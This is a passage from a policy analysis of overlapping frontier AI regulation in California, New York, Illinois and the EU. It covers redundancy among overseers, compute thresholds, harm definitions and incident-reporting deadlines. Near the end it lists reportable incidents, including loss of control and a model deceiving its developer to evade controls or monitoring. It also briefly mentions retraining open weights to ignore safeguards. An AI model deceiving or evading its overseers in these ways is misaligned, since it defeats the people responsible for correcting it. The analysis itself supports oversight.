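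Richards, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, backed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, which he said would give Congress time to develop a federal framework. The Carnegie Endowment pointed out that the proposal would have blocked most state AI laws without putting a federal law in their place. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

A federal law that replaced all three state laws would still leave a developer that sells in Europe with a second set of rules. The state laws are already nearly identical, and they differ more from the EU's rules than from one another. CSIS finds that the EU's rules cover more models, more risks and a wider set of harms than any American state law.

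## The case that an added overseer can weaken the whole

A second regime could leave people less safe than a single one would, and this is a stronger objection to overlapping laws than their cost. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, made this argument about guards at nuclear plants. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to protect American nuclear sites with more guards. Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards could make an attack more likely to succeed.

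He gave three reasons. An extra guard may bring in a fault that defeats all the guards at once, each guard may try less hard because the others are there, and managers may take more risks because they feel protected. Landau's arithmetic leaves out all three effects.

### Common-cause failure

A common-cause failure occurs when several safeguards fail together for one shared reason. Sagan called this a common-mode error, and Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes his warning that "independence in theory (or in design) is not necessarily independence in fact". His example was an airliner's engines. An extra engine can keep the plane flying if the others stop, but it can also explode or catch fire and destroy the aircraft. Sagan assumed that 40% of engine failures are of this kind.

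Suppose that each engine fails on one flight in 1,000 (an invented figure), that the plane can fly on a single engine, and that two in five failures destroy the plane even if another engine still works. Over 10,000 flights, a plane with one engine would crash about 10 times. A plane with two engines would have about 20 engine failures and 8 crashes. A plane with three would have about 30 failures and 12 crashes, more than the plane with one engine. Sagan reports that Boeing used a similar analysis when it gave the 777 two engines instead of three or more.

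An added guard can also be the attacker. In 1984, after death threats against the Indian prime minister, Indira Gandhi, officials posted extra security at her residence. Two of her guards killed her that October. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) describes one as a long-standing favourite and the other as a recent addition. The number of guards was not the only factor, though. After a crackdown on Sikh separatists, other officials had suggested moving Sikh guards to the outer perimeter, but Gandhi refused for political reasons.

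Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, thought that an earlier article in the same journal had overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy. He distinguished failures that one component causes in another from failures that a shared outside cause produces in several components. On this distinction, an added safeguard does damage only if it brings a fault of its own. If it only shares a weakness with the existing safeguards, it is useless in some cases but leaves nobody worse off, apart from the cost.

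*When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes how a backup computer failed to save the Ariane 5 rocket on its first flight, in 1996. The guidance computer produced a number too large for it to handle and shut down. Control passed to an identical backup, which did the same thing milliseconds later. A state law that copies a flawed definition from another state's law likewise provides no backup against that flaw.

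The three regimes from the earlier arithmetic, which each miss 30% of problems, can show how much a shared flaw costs. Suppose that half of those misses have one shared cause, such as a definition that leaves out a certain kind of incident. All three regimes then miss a problem with a probability of about

0.15 + 0.15³ ≈ 0.153.

Three regimes that share a flawed definition together catch about 84.7% of problems, which is more than the 70% that one would catch alone but less than the 97.3% that three independent regimes would catch. These figures, like all the detection rates in this section, are illustrative, since nobody has measured how much any AI regime catches. Adding fifty more regimes with the same definition could not raise detection above 85%, while correcting the definition in all three laws could raise it to more than 99%.

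An added AI regime would do harm the way an exploding engine does only if it created a new danger, such as a leak. A confidential incident report may describe how somebody got past a model's safeguards, and each office that stores a copy is another place it could be stolen from. If each of four offices had an independent 2% chance of leaking its files in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be nearly 8%. This risk is a reason to limit the technical detail in reports, or the number of offices that receive it.

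### Shirking

Shirking occurs when one overseer does less because it expects another to do the work. Sagan thought writers on safety engineering had neglected shirking because machine parts, unlike guards and government agencies, are "unaware of each other's existence". He based his model on research about witnesses to crimes. A lone witness calls the police 75% of the time, and each additional witness lowers the chance that any given person will call by 15 percentage points, according to the summary in Institutional Investor's *Fail safe operations failing to be safe* and a description of the model by Matthew Bunn, a Harvard specialist in nuclear security.

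In this model, two guards do better than one, but a third makes things slightly worse, and with six guards nobody does anything. The result depends heavily on how quickly effort falls as guards are added. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) replaced the subtraction with multiplication, so that each new guard reduces every guard's effectiveness to 85% or 95% of its previous level. The three versions give the following chances that at least one guard does the job.

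| Guards | Each loses 15 points per added guard (Sagan) | Each keeps 85% per added guard (Bunn) | Each keeps 95% per added guard (Bunn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn considers multiplication more plausible because many facilities around the world employ large numbers of guards, and their managers evidently do not believe that effort collapses once there are six.

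The three AI regimes can be treated in the same way. If sharing the task cuts each regime's detection rate from 70% to 30%, the three together catch

1 − 0.7³ = 0.657,

or 65.7% of problems, which is worse than one regime working alone at 70%. They break even when each catches about 33%. For two regimes the break-even rate is about 45%. So with three regimes, each could lose half its effectiveness, falling to 35%, and the group would still do slightly better than a single regime at full strength. Shirking has to be severe before it cancels the benefit of extra regimes, but moderate shirking can waste most of that benefit.

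Real cases of shirking are hard to identify. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suggests NASA's Genesis spacecraft as one. It crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down, after more than 100 people had reviewed it. Norman suspects that nobody noticed partly because there were so many reviewers. He may be right, but the outcome would look the same if all the reviewers had checked the switches against one faulty drawing, which would be a common-cause failure, not shirking.

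Officials can also leave work to one another for good reasons. If a small office in Sacramento knows that New York regulators are already questioning a developer about an incident, it may sensibly spend the week on one that only California has heard about. Regulators are then slightly less likely to detect problems in the shared incident but more likely to detect them in the other. This becomes dangerous when each office assumes the other is asking the questions and neither checks.

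### Overcompensation

People who feel better protected sometimes take more risks. Sagan cited research finding that child-proof caps on aspirin bottles led to more poisonings because parents left the bottles outside the medicine cabinet.

Farnam Street also reprints an analysis that attributes the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger to managers' reliance on a backup seal. A joint in the shuttle's booster rocket had two rubber O-rings, the second meant to seal the joint if the first leaked. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, NASA's contractor, worried about the effect of cold weather on the first ring. Four of its senior managers at first supported a delay, but changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the backup. The cold had stiffened both rings. The official inquiry, by contrast, stressed pressure to launch, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan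 argued that NASA had gradually come to accept deviations as normal.

If the managers did rely on the second ring, they took a risk because they had a backup and overlooked that one cause could disable both rings. Making both errors could be dangerous in AI too. Suppose a developer believes three regimes together catch 97.3% of dangerous problems, so that 2.7% get through instead of the 30% that one regime would miss. It could then release about eleven times as many risky models and expect no more harm than before. But if the regimes share a blind spot and catch only 84.7%, more than five times as many dangerous problems would get through as with one regime and the original number of releases.

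Developers are unlikely to reason so neatly, and a more realistic worry is that managers will treat a filing as proof of safety. The state laws do not require any official to agree with a transparency report before the model is released. If four offices have received paperwork on a model and none has objected, an engineer who wants another month of testing may find it harder to persuade a manager, even if none of the offices has examined the model.

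Norman adds to Sagan's list the problem that dedicated workers get around safety measures that slow them down, for example by propping open locked doors or writing down difficult passwords. An engineer who knows that putting a concern in writing could start reporting deadlines in California, New York, Illinois and Brussels might mention it in conversation instead. Regulators under every regime that depends on the developer's records would then know less, so the added regime would directly weaken the others.

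### The regulatory commons

Sagan's guards have already been ordered to protect the plant. In *Recognizing the Regulatory Commons* (2003), the law professor William Buzbee asked why a problem that several authorities could deal with sometimes has no regulator at all. His answer borrows from the tragedy of the commons, in which herders ruin a shared pasture because each gains from adding an animal while everyone bears the damage.

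When several regulators share a problem, one that acts must supply all the staff and money and face the conflict with industry alone, but it receives only part of the benefit and perhaps little credit. A regulator that does nothing can point to others who might have acted, and voters often cannot tell whom to blame. Urban sprawl was one of Buzbee's examples, since road building, zoning and taxes all contribute to it and different levels of government control them.

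Suppose an inquiry into a weakness in AI models would cost a state $1 million and prevent $2.4 million of harm, spread equally over California, New York and Illinois. Each state would gain only $800,000, so none would have a financial reason to pay for the inquiry on its own, though the three together would come out $1.4 million ahead. A national regulator would count the whole benefit and go ahead. The three states would also go ahead if they agreed to split the cost.

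The history of frontier AI laws only partly fits this theory. Three states passed laws, although the theory suggests that each would leave the matter to Congress. Their politicians wanted credit for acting, and the later states saved effort by copying. The theory better fits work that is unlikely to earn legislators credit or votes, such as searching for dangers that no existing law covers.

In later work, Buzbee defended federal laws that set a minimum standard and leave the states free to go further. He did not conclude that a single regulator should take over. His theory supports making somebody responsible for a shared problem, which Congress could do without abolishing the state laws.

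### How strong the effects are

Sagan's argument shows that extra guards can do harm if the effects he describes are strong enough, but no public data showed how strong they were. Bunn stresses that the argument is a warning and that Sagan did not recommend against hiring more guards. The general tendency in engineering is more favourable to redundancy. Paté-Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004), in *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability*, agree that backups rarely fail independently, but find that adding one generally still makes the system less likely to fail.

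Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* uses a computer simulation of a guarded site to test Sagan's mechanisms one at a time. The site starts with eight guards and needs ten, and officials hire more whenever security seems too low. When new guards might be infiltrators, security improved at first but fell before reaching its target, because managers could properly supervise only ten guards. Shirking alone wasted effort without causing a collapse, though it made the infiltration problem worse. Overcompensation alone did not backfire either, but the site kept expanding until its guards were barely adequate.

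The simulation's result on shirking depends on the assumption that guards slacken only when there are more of them than the site needs, so the site can reach its target of ten before anyone shirks. In the model, a site that needs ten guards and hires twelve gets the work of only 8.4. The simulation therefore gives little support to the view that AI already has enough regulators. Its more useful finding is that security stayed near the target when managers expanded their capacity to supervise guards as they hired more.

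Adding overseers can also make each one try harder. Bunn cites interviews in which guards at some American nuclear plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned. With enough colleagues, they might stay and fight. Similarly, a small state office may hesitate to challenge a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but be more willing to when two other states are asking the same questions.

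Bunn points out that hiring guards in a hurry can lower standards, and he found some evidence that this happened at American plants after 2001. AI regulators could face a similar problem, since few people can evaluate a frontier model and most of them can earn more at a developer. If New York hires two specialists who would otherwise have joined the AI Office's 36-person unit, the added regime weakens the existing one even though nobody is shirking.

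The comparison with guards has limits too. Ghaffarzadegan reports that George Apostolakis, an expert on nuclear risk, doubted that adding guards counts as redundancy, because one guard cannot necessarily do another's job. That applies more strongly to regulators. Cal OES cannot leave model evaluations to Illinois's emergency agency, which does not carry them out, and California has no auditor who might do less because Illinois has one. Shirking is a serious risk only where two bodies have the same task. For frontier AI, those are mostly the state offices that will receive the same incident reports, which are also the most exposed to the risks of a shared definition.

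A second regime can also reveal that the first has failed. Bunn notes that a larger guard force makes it possible to require two people for any critical task, so that each watches the other. If New York's office investigated an incident that California's had received and ignored, the Californian officials would have to explain themselves. All three states elect their attorneys general, and an ambitious one may be glad to find something a colleague elsewhere missed. This pressure discourages shirking only if somebody can compare what the offices did, so it weakens if each office keeps its files to itself.

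### Predictions for AI regulation

Each of these mechanisms leads to a prediction that researchers or auditors could check once the New York and Illinois laws are in force.

| Mechanism | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Shirking | Agencies wait for one another: an office asks fewer questions about an incident when other offices have the same report | Offices pursue shared reports at least as hard as reports that only they received |
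| Common-cause failure | Laws with the same flawed definition miss the same incidents | Incidents missing from one state's files usually appear in another's |
| Overcompensation | Developers treat a filing as proof of safety, and test less or release riskier models after making it | Testing before release stays as thorough as it was, or becomes more so |
| Regulatory commons | A problem that several offices could take up waits longer for an inquiry than one that clearly belongs to a single office | Offices compete to open the inquiry |

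The prediction about shared definitions is the easiest to quantify. Suppose journalists, outside researchers and whistleblowers uncover 100 incidents that ought to concern a regulator, and each of three states has 70 of them on file. If the states miss incidents independently, about 3 of the 100 should be missing from all three sets of files. If half of each state's misses come from a shared definition, about 15 should be missing from all three. The difference is large enough to notice even with a fairly rough list, although an incident could also be missing from all three because the developer hid it from everyone.

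Shirking is harder to detect in ordinary records. If California's office asks fewer questions per incident in 2027 than in 2026, it may be relying on New York or may have more reports to read. Overcompensation is even harder to detect, because developers may shorten their tests for many reasons, including competition and better testing tools.

Bunn recommended settling the argument about guards with performance tests, in which mock attackers try to break into a real facility. An outside team could test regulators in a similar way by sending an office a series of invented incident reports. The team would tell the office that it was the only recipient of half the reports and that two other states had also received the other half, then count the follow-up questions. Bunn warned that people who know they are in a test may not shirk as they normally would, and that guard forces should not design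 tests of their own shirking. The offices would therefore need to agree to the exercise in advance without knowing which reports were invented.

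## Which models, developers and harms each regime covers

The three states define a frontier model the same way, so any flaw in the definition affects all three laws. The EU sets a lower compute threshold, has no revenue test and defines harm much more broadly, so comparing its rules with the states' quickly shows what all three leave out.

### The compute thresholds

The states' threshold of 10^26 FLOP predates their laws. President Biden used it in an executive order of October 2023, which CSIS, a Washington think tank, identifies as the reference point for most state bills. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but Californian legislators had already put the threshold in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. California used it again in SB 53, and New York and Illinois copied it from that law. A pending Massachusetts bill also includes it.

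The EU has two compute thresholds. According to CSIS, developers of models above 10^23 FLOP have basic duties on technical documentation and copyright, and the duties for systemic risk begin at 10^25. Crossing the higher threshold only creates a presumption of systemic risk. A developer can try to persuade the Commission that its model poses no such risk, and the AI Office can designate a model below the threshold that does. The Act lists factors to consider in such cases, including the model's benchmark results and the number of businesses in Europe that use it.

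No state official has this discretion. An abandoned version of SB 53 would have required California's Attorney General to send the legislature a proposal if smaller developers might create substantial catastrophic risk. Even then, covering those developers would have required the legislature to pass another law.

Suppose a company trains a model with 5×10^25 FLOP, enough to train one trillion parameters on about 8.3 trillion tokens, and sells it in Europe and the United States. The EU presumes that the model poses systemic risk, so the company must notify the Commission within two weeks and meet all the duties for such models. California, New York and Illinois do not class it as a frontier model, so the company need not publish a transparency report for it, and an accident involving it is not a critical safety incident, regardless of how many people are hurt. Training another model above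 10^26 FLOP would make the company a frontier developer, but these state rules would still not cover the smaller model.

Further training can make the model a frontier model under state law, because the states also count compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If the company uses another 6×10^25 FLOP for reinforcement learning, the total reaches 1.1×10^26 FLOP and the model qualifies in all three states. Usually only the developer knows the running total.

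Outsiders have to estimate how much compute was used to train each model. CSIS cites figures from the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 tracked three models above 10^26 operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. On that count, the EU's strictest duties would apply to about eighteen models, and the state laws would apply to three, from two developers, xAI and OpenAI. METR's list of developers covered by the state laws also includes Google and Anthropic. Epoch's count is out of date because developers have released many models since May, but the disagreement shows how hard it is to tell from outside which developers the state laws cover.

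### The revenue test

The states' $500 million revenue test uses revenue from the previous calendar year. If a company earns $400 million in 2026 and $5 billion in 2027, it does not become a large frontier developer until January 2028, even if it sold one of the world's most capable models throughout 2027. A lab that has raised billions from investors does not qualify while it has no revenue. The test includes affiliates' revenue, so a large technology company cannot avoid it by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary.

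In California, a frontier developer below the revenue threshold must still report critical safety incidents and publish a short transparency report. It does not have to write a framework or publish summaries of its risk assessments. The EU's duties for systemic risk apply regardless of a company's revenue.

The state laws mostly don't cover companies that modify other people's models. California's definition of a frontier developer counts only the computing power the company itself used or intends to use. Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a model trained with 2×10^26 FLOP, and another company spends $100,000 on retraining it to ignore its safeguards. The second company has no duties as a frontier developer, although its version may be more dangerous. CSIS notes that the EU places light transparency duties on companies that fine-tune models.

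### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder and chief science officer Jared Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had been trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. AI companies normally keep such figures secret, and Kaplan added that outsiders' estimates had typically been too high. Another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, said the same that day, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) from the Chinese news site IT之家. He argued that a threshold of 10^26 by itself can miss highly capable models, and that it had kept the Hugging Face breach outside the law's scope.

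The figures include reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform*, a pseudonymous forum post (backslashN, 2026), so they are comparable with figures counted the states' way. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could be exceptions that exceed 10^26, and suggested that the first version of Fable 5 might have needed 3×10^26.

If Nesov is right, Anthropic is a frontier developer and the state laws cover its flagship models, but not most of the other Claude models it released in 2026. Anthropic can still publish a model card for each of these other models, and the EU presumes that any trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. But no state could penalise Anthropic for leaving the risk assessment out of one of these cards.

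### How quickly the threshold goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. If a capability needs C₀ FLOP today, then after t years it needs

C(t) = C₀ / 6^t.

If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need only 10^25 in about 15 months (log 10 / log 6 ≈ 1.29 years). The requirement would fall to 5×10^25 FLOP, the size of the model in the example above, in less than five months.

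The New York and Illinois laws start fifteen months after Newsom signed SB 53. With the training compute needed for a given capability falling sixfold a year, a capability that took 10^26 operations when he signed will take about 10^25 when those laws start. If that rate has held since Biden's order, a capability that needed 10^26 operations then would need about 3×10^23 now, not far above the EU's threshold for basic paperwork.

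The rate is uncertain. A tenfold fall takes 25 months if efficiency only triples each year, but one year if it improves tenfold. The sixfold figure is also an average over many abilities, and efficiency may improve much more slowly for some of them.

Developers can use better algorithms to build stronger models with the same amount of computing, so the newest models may stay above a fixed threshold. But the threshold might miss models that match the leaders of a year or two earlier with less computing. This gap matters most for dangers that don't depend on how a model ranks against others. A model that can give expert help with a biological weapon remains just as dangerous after a better model comes out. Ranking matters more for cyberattacks, because defenders can use the better model to find and fix weaknesses first.

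CSIS points out that the threshold could also become too low. If models trained with 10^26 FLOP went for months without a serious incident, legislators might reasonably raise it to 10^27 and spare developers the paperwork on models that have proved safe.

### The argument over 10^25

Anthropic wants to lower the threshold. When it supported SB 53, it called 10^26 a starting point, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers' models, IT之家 reports. McCandlish said the change might affect Anthropic more than most other developers because the company believes its training is more efficient than theirs. The extra work for Anthropic would probably be modest, though, since any company that sells these models in Europe already has to assess their risks there.

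David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, opposes the lower threshold. In October 2026 he criticized a federal bill, drafted by Anthropic, that would treat models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. He wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as drafted "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). At the end of November he added that leading models use about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold. He argued that the cost would fall hardest on smaller firms and independent developers, as EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports.

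Sacks is right that many more companies could reach 10^25. At the prices used earlier, a 10^26 run costs about $140 million, so a 10^25 run costs about $14 million. Plenty of startups can raise that much, and the price will fall as chips improve.

If Congress or the states lowered the compute threshold but kept the $500 million revenue test, startups and independent developers would still be exempt from most of the duties. Without the revenue test, Sacks's objection would be strong. Supporters of a lower threshold therefore have good reason to insist on keeping the test, even though it also exempts some well-funded laboratories.

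His comparison with 10^27 is weaker, at least for Anthropic. Four days after he made it, the company disclosed that some of the models that advanced the frontier that year used less than 10^26, or less than ten times the proposed threshold. The largest models may well be near 10^27, though. On the sixfold estimate, a 10^25 run today produces roughly what a 10^27 run would have produced 31 months ago. Some of the models a lower threshold would add are therefore well behind the leaders, and a long risk assessment of each would waste time. Legislators could allow a shorter assessment for a model that closely resembles an older, safe one, much as the EU's Code already does for outside evaluation.

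If the compute needed to reach a given capability keeps falling sixfold a year, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP would gain only about 15 months. After that, developers could achieve with 10^25 FLOP what now takes 10^26, and there would be the same argument for lowering the threshold to 10^24.

### Measures other than compute

Newsom gave this kind of problem as a reason for vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, warning that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the large ones the bill covered. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold and so leaves the same gap. He may have minded the gap less because SB 53 demands much less of developers.

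Another definition, in a Michigan bill, would cover a model that cost more than $5 million in computing if its developer had spent over $100 million on models in the previous year. CSIS thinks the bill's sponsors had DeepSeek-R1 in mind, a capable Chinese model that reportedly cost only $6 million. A threshold in dollars also goes out of date, because better algorithms and cheaper chips reduce the cost of a given capability.

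An earlier version of New York's bill had a separate category for distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model and can be nearly as good at a fraction of the cost. CSIS suggests that legislators dropped the category because developers might find other ways to make small, powerful models. That is a reason to look for a broader category, but dropping this one left small models outside the law however they were made.

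Companies could also measure the results of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that developers set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Developers would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. He meant this to pace development, but a law could use the same measure to decide which models to cover. A more efficient algorithm lowers the loss without using more compute, so a threshold based on loss would account for improvements that a compute threshold misses. But pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that, as Kaplan notes, teaches models to solve science problems and write code, so two models with the same loss could have very different abilities.

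McCandlish wants regulators to consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of the training run. Capability is closest to what regulators care about, but they can measure it only after some training, and the results depend on who runs the tests. The EU's combination of a compute threshold and case-by-case designation seems the best of these options. With the threshold, developers can know early and fairly clearly whether a model is covered, and officials can add a smaller model when tests or experience show that it is dangerous. This depends on a small AI Office unit noticing such models soon enough, and a model might be on sale for months before anyone designated it.

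### Catastrophic risk and systemic risk

The state laws set the threshold for catastrophic risk at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also contribute by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. CSIS credits SB 53 with adding loss of control, and the later state laws also include it.

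The EU's definition of systemic risk contains no number. It covers risks that come from the capabilities of the most advanced models and significantly affect the European market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Code signatories must always consider four risks, including harmful manipulation, which is not on the states' list.

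Some invented cases show how far apart the definitions are:

- A model writes personalised messages that mislead millions of voters before an election. A Code signatory should have assessed this risk before release. Nobody dies and no property is damaged, so the states' definition leaves it out.
- Criminals use a model for 2,000 separate frauds that cost $1 million each. The total is $2 billion, but no single incident comes near the states' threshold.
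- A model makes an error in an engineering calculation, and a bridge collapses and kills 60 people. This is above the states' casualty threshold, but the model did not help with a weapon, commit a crime or evade anyone's control.
- A model acting alone attacks a hospital network, which causes 40 deaths and $900 million in damage. This is the kind of event that the state laws are about, yet it falls just short of both figures.

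The EU's approach could reach all four, though the bridge is doubtful, because a weaker model might have made the same mistake.

There is a reasonable case for the narrower definition. Fraud and election interference are already illegal, and a safety team that has to consider every effect on society has less time for the few risks that could kill thousands of people. Developers can also argue for a long time about what counts as a "significant impact". But smaller harms are often early signs of larger ones. A team that studies how a model misled voters, for example, might learn how it could manipulate its developer's staff.

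The exact figures matter less for risk assessment than the last case suggests. Before release, nobody can say whether a possible cyberattack would cost $900 million or $1.1 billion, so a careful developer has to assess it anyway. The figures would matter more if an official had to apply them, because the developer and the government would then have strong reason to dispute the estimate. Anthropic's draft federal bill would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

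### Models used only inside the company

The EU's rules cover more of the models on sale than any state law does, but state laws are clearer about models that a developer uses only internally. Such a model can still cause harm outside the company if someone steals a copy or if it breaks into other computers while working for the developer's engineers.

California's duties on internal use can begin as soon as a large developer starts training a model with more than 10^26 operations. The public learns little from them, because the summaries sent to Cal OES are confidential and the developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report until it makes the model available to others.

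The EU's duties depend on the company placing the model on the European market. A Code signatory that plans to sell a model there must start assessing it during development, but it is less clear whether the duties cover a model that will never go on sale. The Act's preamble exempts some models that a company uses purely for internal processes, but also states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A preamble helps courts interpret an EU law's articles but cannot create a duty by itself.

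Anthropic has models of this kind. According to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the charts that Kaplan published include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, and the last is well above Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest Claude model on sale. The statement about 10^26 concerned released models, so it doesn't establish how much compute these three used. If the November model used 3×10^26 FLOP, Cal OES should receive a summary of the risks from its internal use. If it used 8×10^25, none of the three state laws covers it and the EU's duties may not apply unless Anthropic decides to sell it in Europe, so the company's most capable model could have the fewest legal duties.

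The compute threshold, the revenue test and the place of use combine as follows.

| Model and developer | EU duties for systemic risk | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| 2×10^26 FLOP, on sale, developer's revenue $20 billion | Presumed to apply | All duties apply |
| 2×10^26 FLOP, on sale, developer's revenue $300 million | Presumed to apply | Most duties do not apply |
| 2×10^26 FLOP, internal use only, revenue $20 billion | Doubtful unless the company means to sell it in Europe | The framework covers it; no transparency report |
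| 5×10^25 FLOP, on sale, revenue $20 billion | Presumed to apply | Not a frontier model |
| 5×10^25 FLOP, internal use only, revenue $20 billion | Doubtful unless the company means to sell it in Europe | Not a frontier model |
| 8×10^24 FLOP, on sale, revenue $20 billion | Only if the AI Office designates it | Not a frontier model |

### The price of a shared definition

The shared definition saves developers some work, since they can add up each model's compute once and use the total in all three states. It also means that New York's and Illinois's laws, like California's, leave out the model trained with 5×10^25 operations, as will Massachusetts's if its bill passes. The EU's is the only binding regime that covers the model, and most of what the AI Office learns about it will stay confidential.

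States could impose the same duties but use different thresholds. Suppose Illinois lowered its compute threshold to 10^25 operations while California and New York kept their higher ones. A developer that sells in all three states would have to prepare a transparency report for its 5×10^25 model under Illinois law, and anyone in the country could read it. The rules would not conflict, but the developer would have more reports to write, and companies would complain, with some justification, that Illinois was setting national policy.

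If all three states lowered their thresholds to 10^25, they would match the EU's presumption and cover many more models. But at the sixfold rate, the new threshold would be as far out of date after 15 months as 10^26 is today. The EU could then designate a smaller model that turned out to be dangerous, but the states would have to change their laws again.

California has the next opportunity to change the definition. Ziosi and colleagues list which companies to cover among the decisions the state faces in implementing SB 53. The first recommendations from its Department of Technology are due by January 2027, within weeks of Anthropic's disclosure. If the legislature lowers California's threshold, New York and Illinois will keep the old one until they adopt the new one.

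## Incident reporting: triggers, deadlines and recipients

All four binding regimes require frontier developers to report certain incidents to a government office. California, New York and Illinois set their deadlines by statute, in *California SB 53* (State of California, 2025), *Section 1422 Reporting* (New York State Senate, 2026) and the act passed by the Illinois General Assembly. The EU's deadlines are in the Code of Practice's *Safety & Security Chapter* (European Commission) and depend on the type of harm.

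| Regime and event | Deadline | What starts the clock | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, critical safety incident | 15 days | Discovering the incident | Cal OES |
| New York, critical safety incident (from 1 January 2027) | 72 hours | Determining that one has occurred, or knowing enough to reasonably believe it | Office within the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois, critical safety incident (from 1 January 2027) | 72 hours | Knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General |
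| All three states, imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Discovering that the incident poses the risk | Police, a public safety agency or another appropriate authority |
| EU Code, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Becoming aware of the model's involvement | AI Office, and national authorities where applicable |
| EU Code, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | As above | As above |
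| EU Code, death of a person | 10 days | As above | As above |
| EU Code, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | As above | As above |

The EU deadlines apply to developers that follow the Code. The AI Act itself only requires a report "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Meta has not signed the Code, so it has no fixed deadline for reporting.

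The 24-hour report goes to whichever authority suits the danger, such as the police, which need not be the office that handles AI incidents. Illinois clearly requires the 72-hour report as well. California and New York make their ordinary deadlines "subject to" the 24-hour rule, so a lawyer might argue that the 24-hour report replaces the ordinary one, but a developer would take a needless risk by relying on that argument.

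### What starts the clock

California's 15-day deadline runs from the discovery of an incident, while the three-day deadlines in New York and Illinois run from when the developer has good grounds to believe one has happened. The reports can therefore be due much more than 12 days apart. Suppose engineers have those grounds on day 1 but can't confirm the incident until day 25. The New York and Illinois reports are due by day 4, but on a strict reading of "discovering", California's is not due until day 40.

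New York's wording came out of negotiations over the RAISE Act. Governor Hochul had proposed California's 15-day deadline and a duty to report only incidents that had definitely occurred. Legislative leaders won a shorter deadline and a lower standard of certainty, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025).

The EU Code's reporting period also starts early, when a signatory becomes aware that its model was involved in an incident. The signatory need only suspect "with reasonable likelihood" that the model caused the harm.

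Under every regime, a company can report an incident only after someone there notices it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Code signatories must look for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, and must tell users and other companies how to report incidents to them. State statutes require a large developer's framework to describe how it identifies incidents but set no minimum standard for doing so, so a developer that looks less carefully will have fewer incidents to report to Cal OES.

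All three states will also accept reports from the public. Officials must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

### Four kinds of critical safety incident

California's definition of a critical safety incident has four categories. Illinois repeats them almost word for word, and Sidhu and colleagues report that New York adopted them too:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
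- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The first three categories require harm to have happened already, but the amount required varies widely. Theft of model weights or loss of control qualifies if it causes even a minor injury, such as a broken finger. The second category covers only harm on the scale of a catastrophic risk, so it excludes the hypothetical attack on a hospital network that killed 40 people. That attack would still have to be reported under the third category if the developer had lost control of the model.

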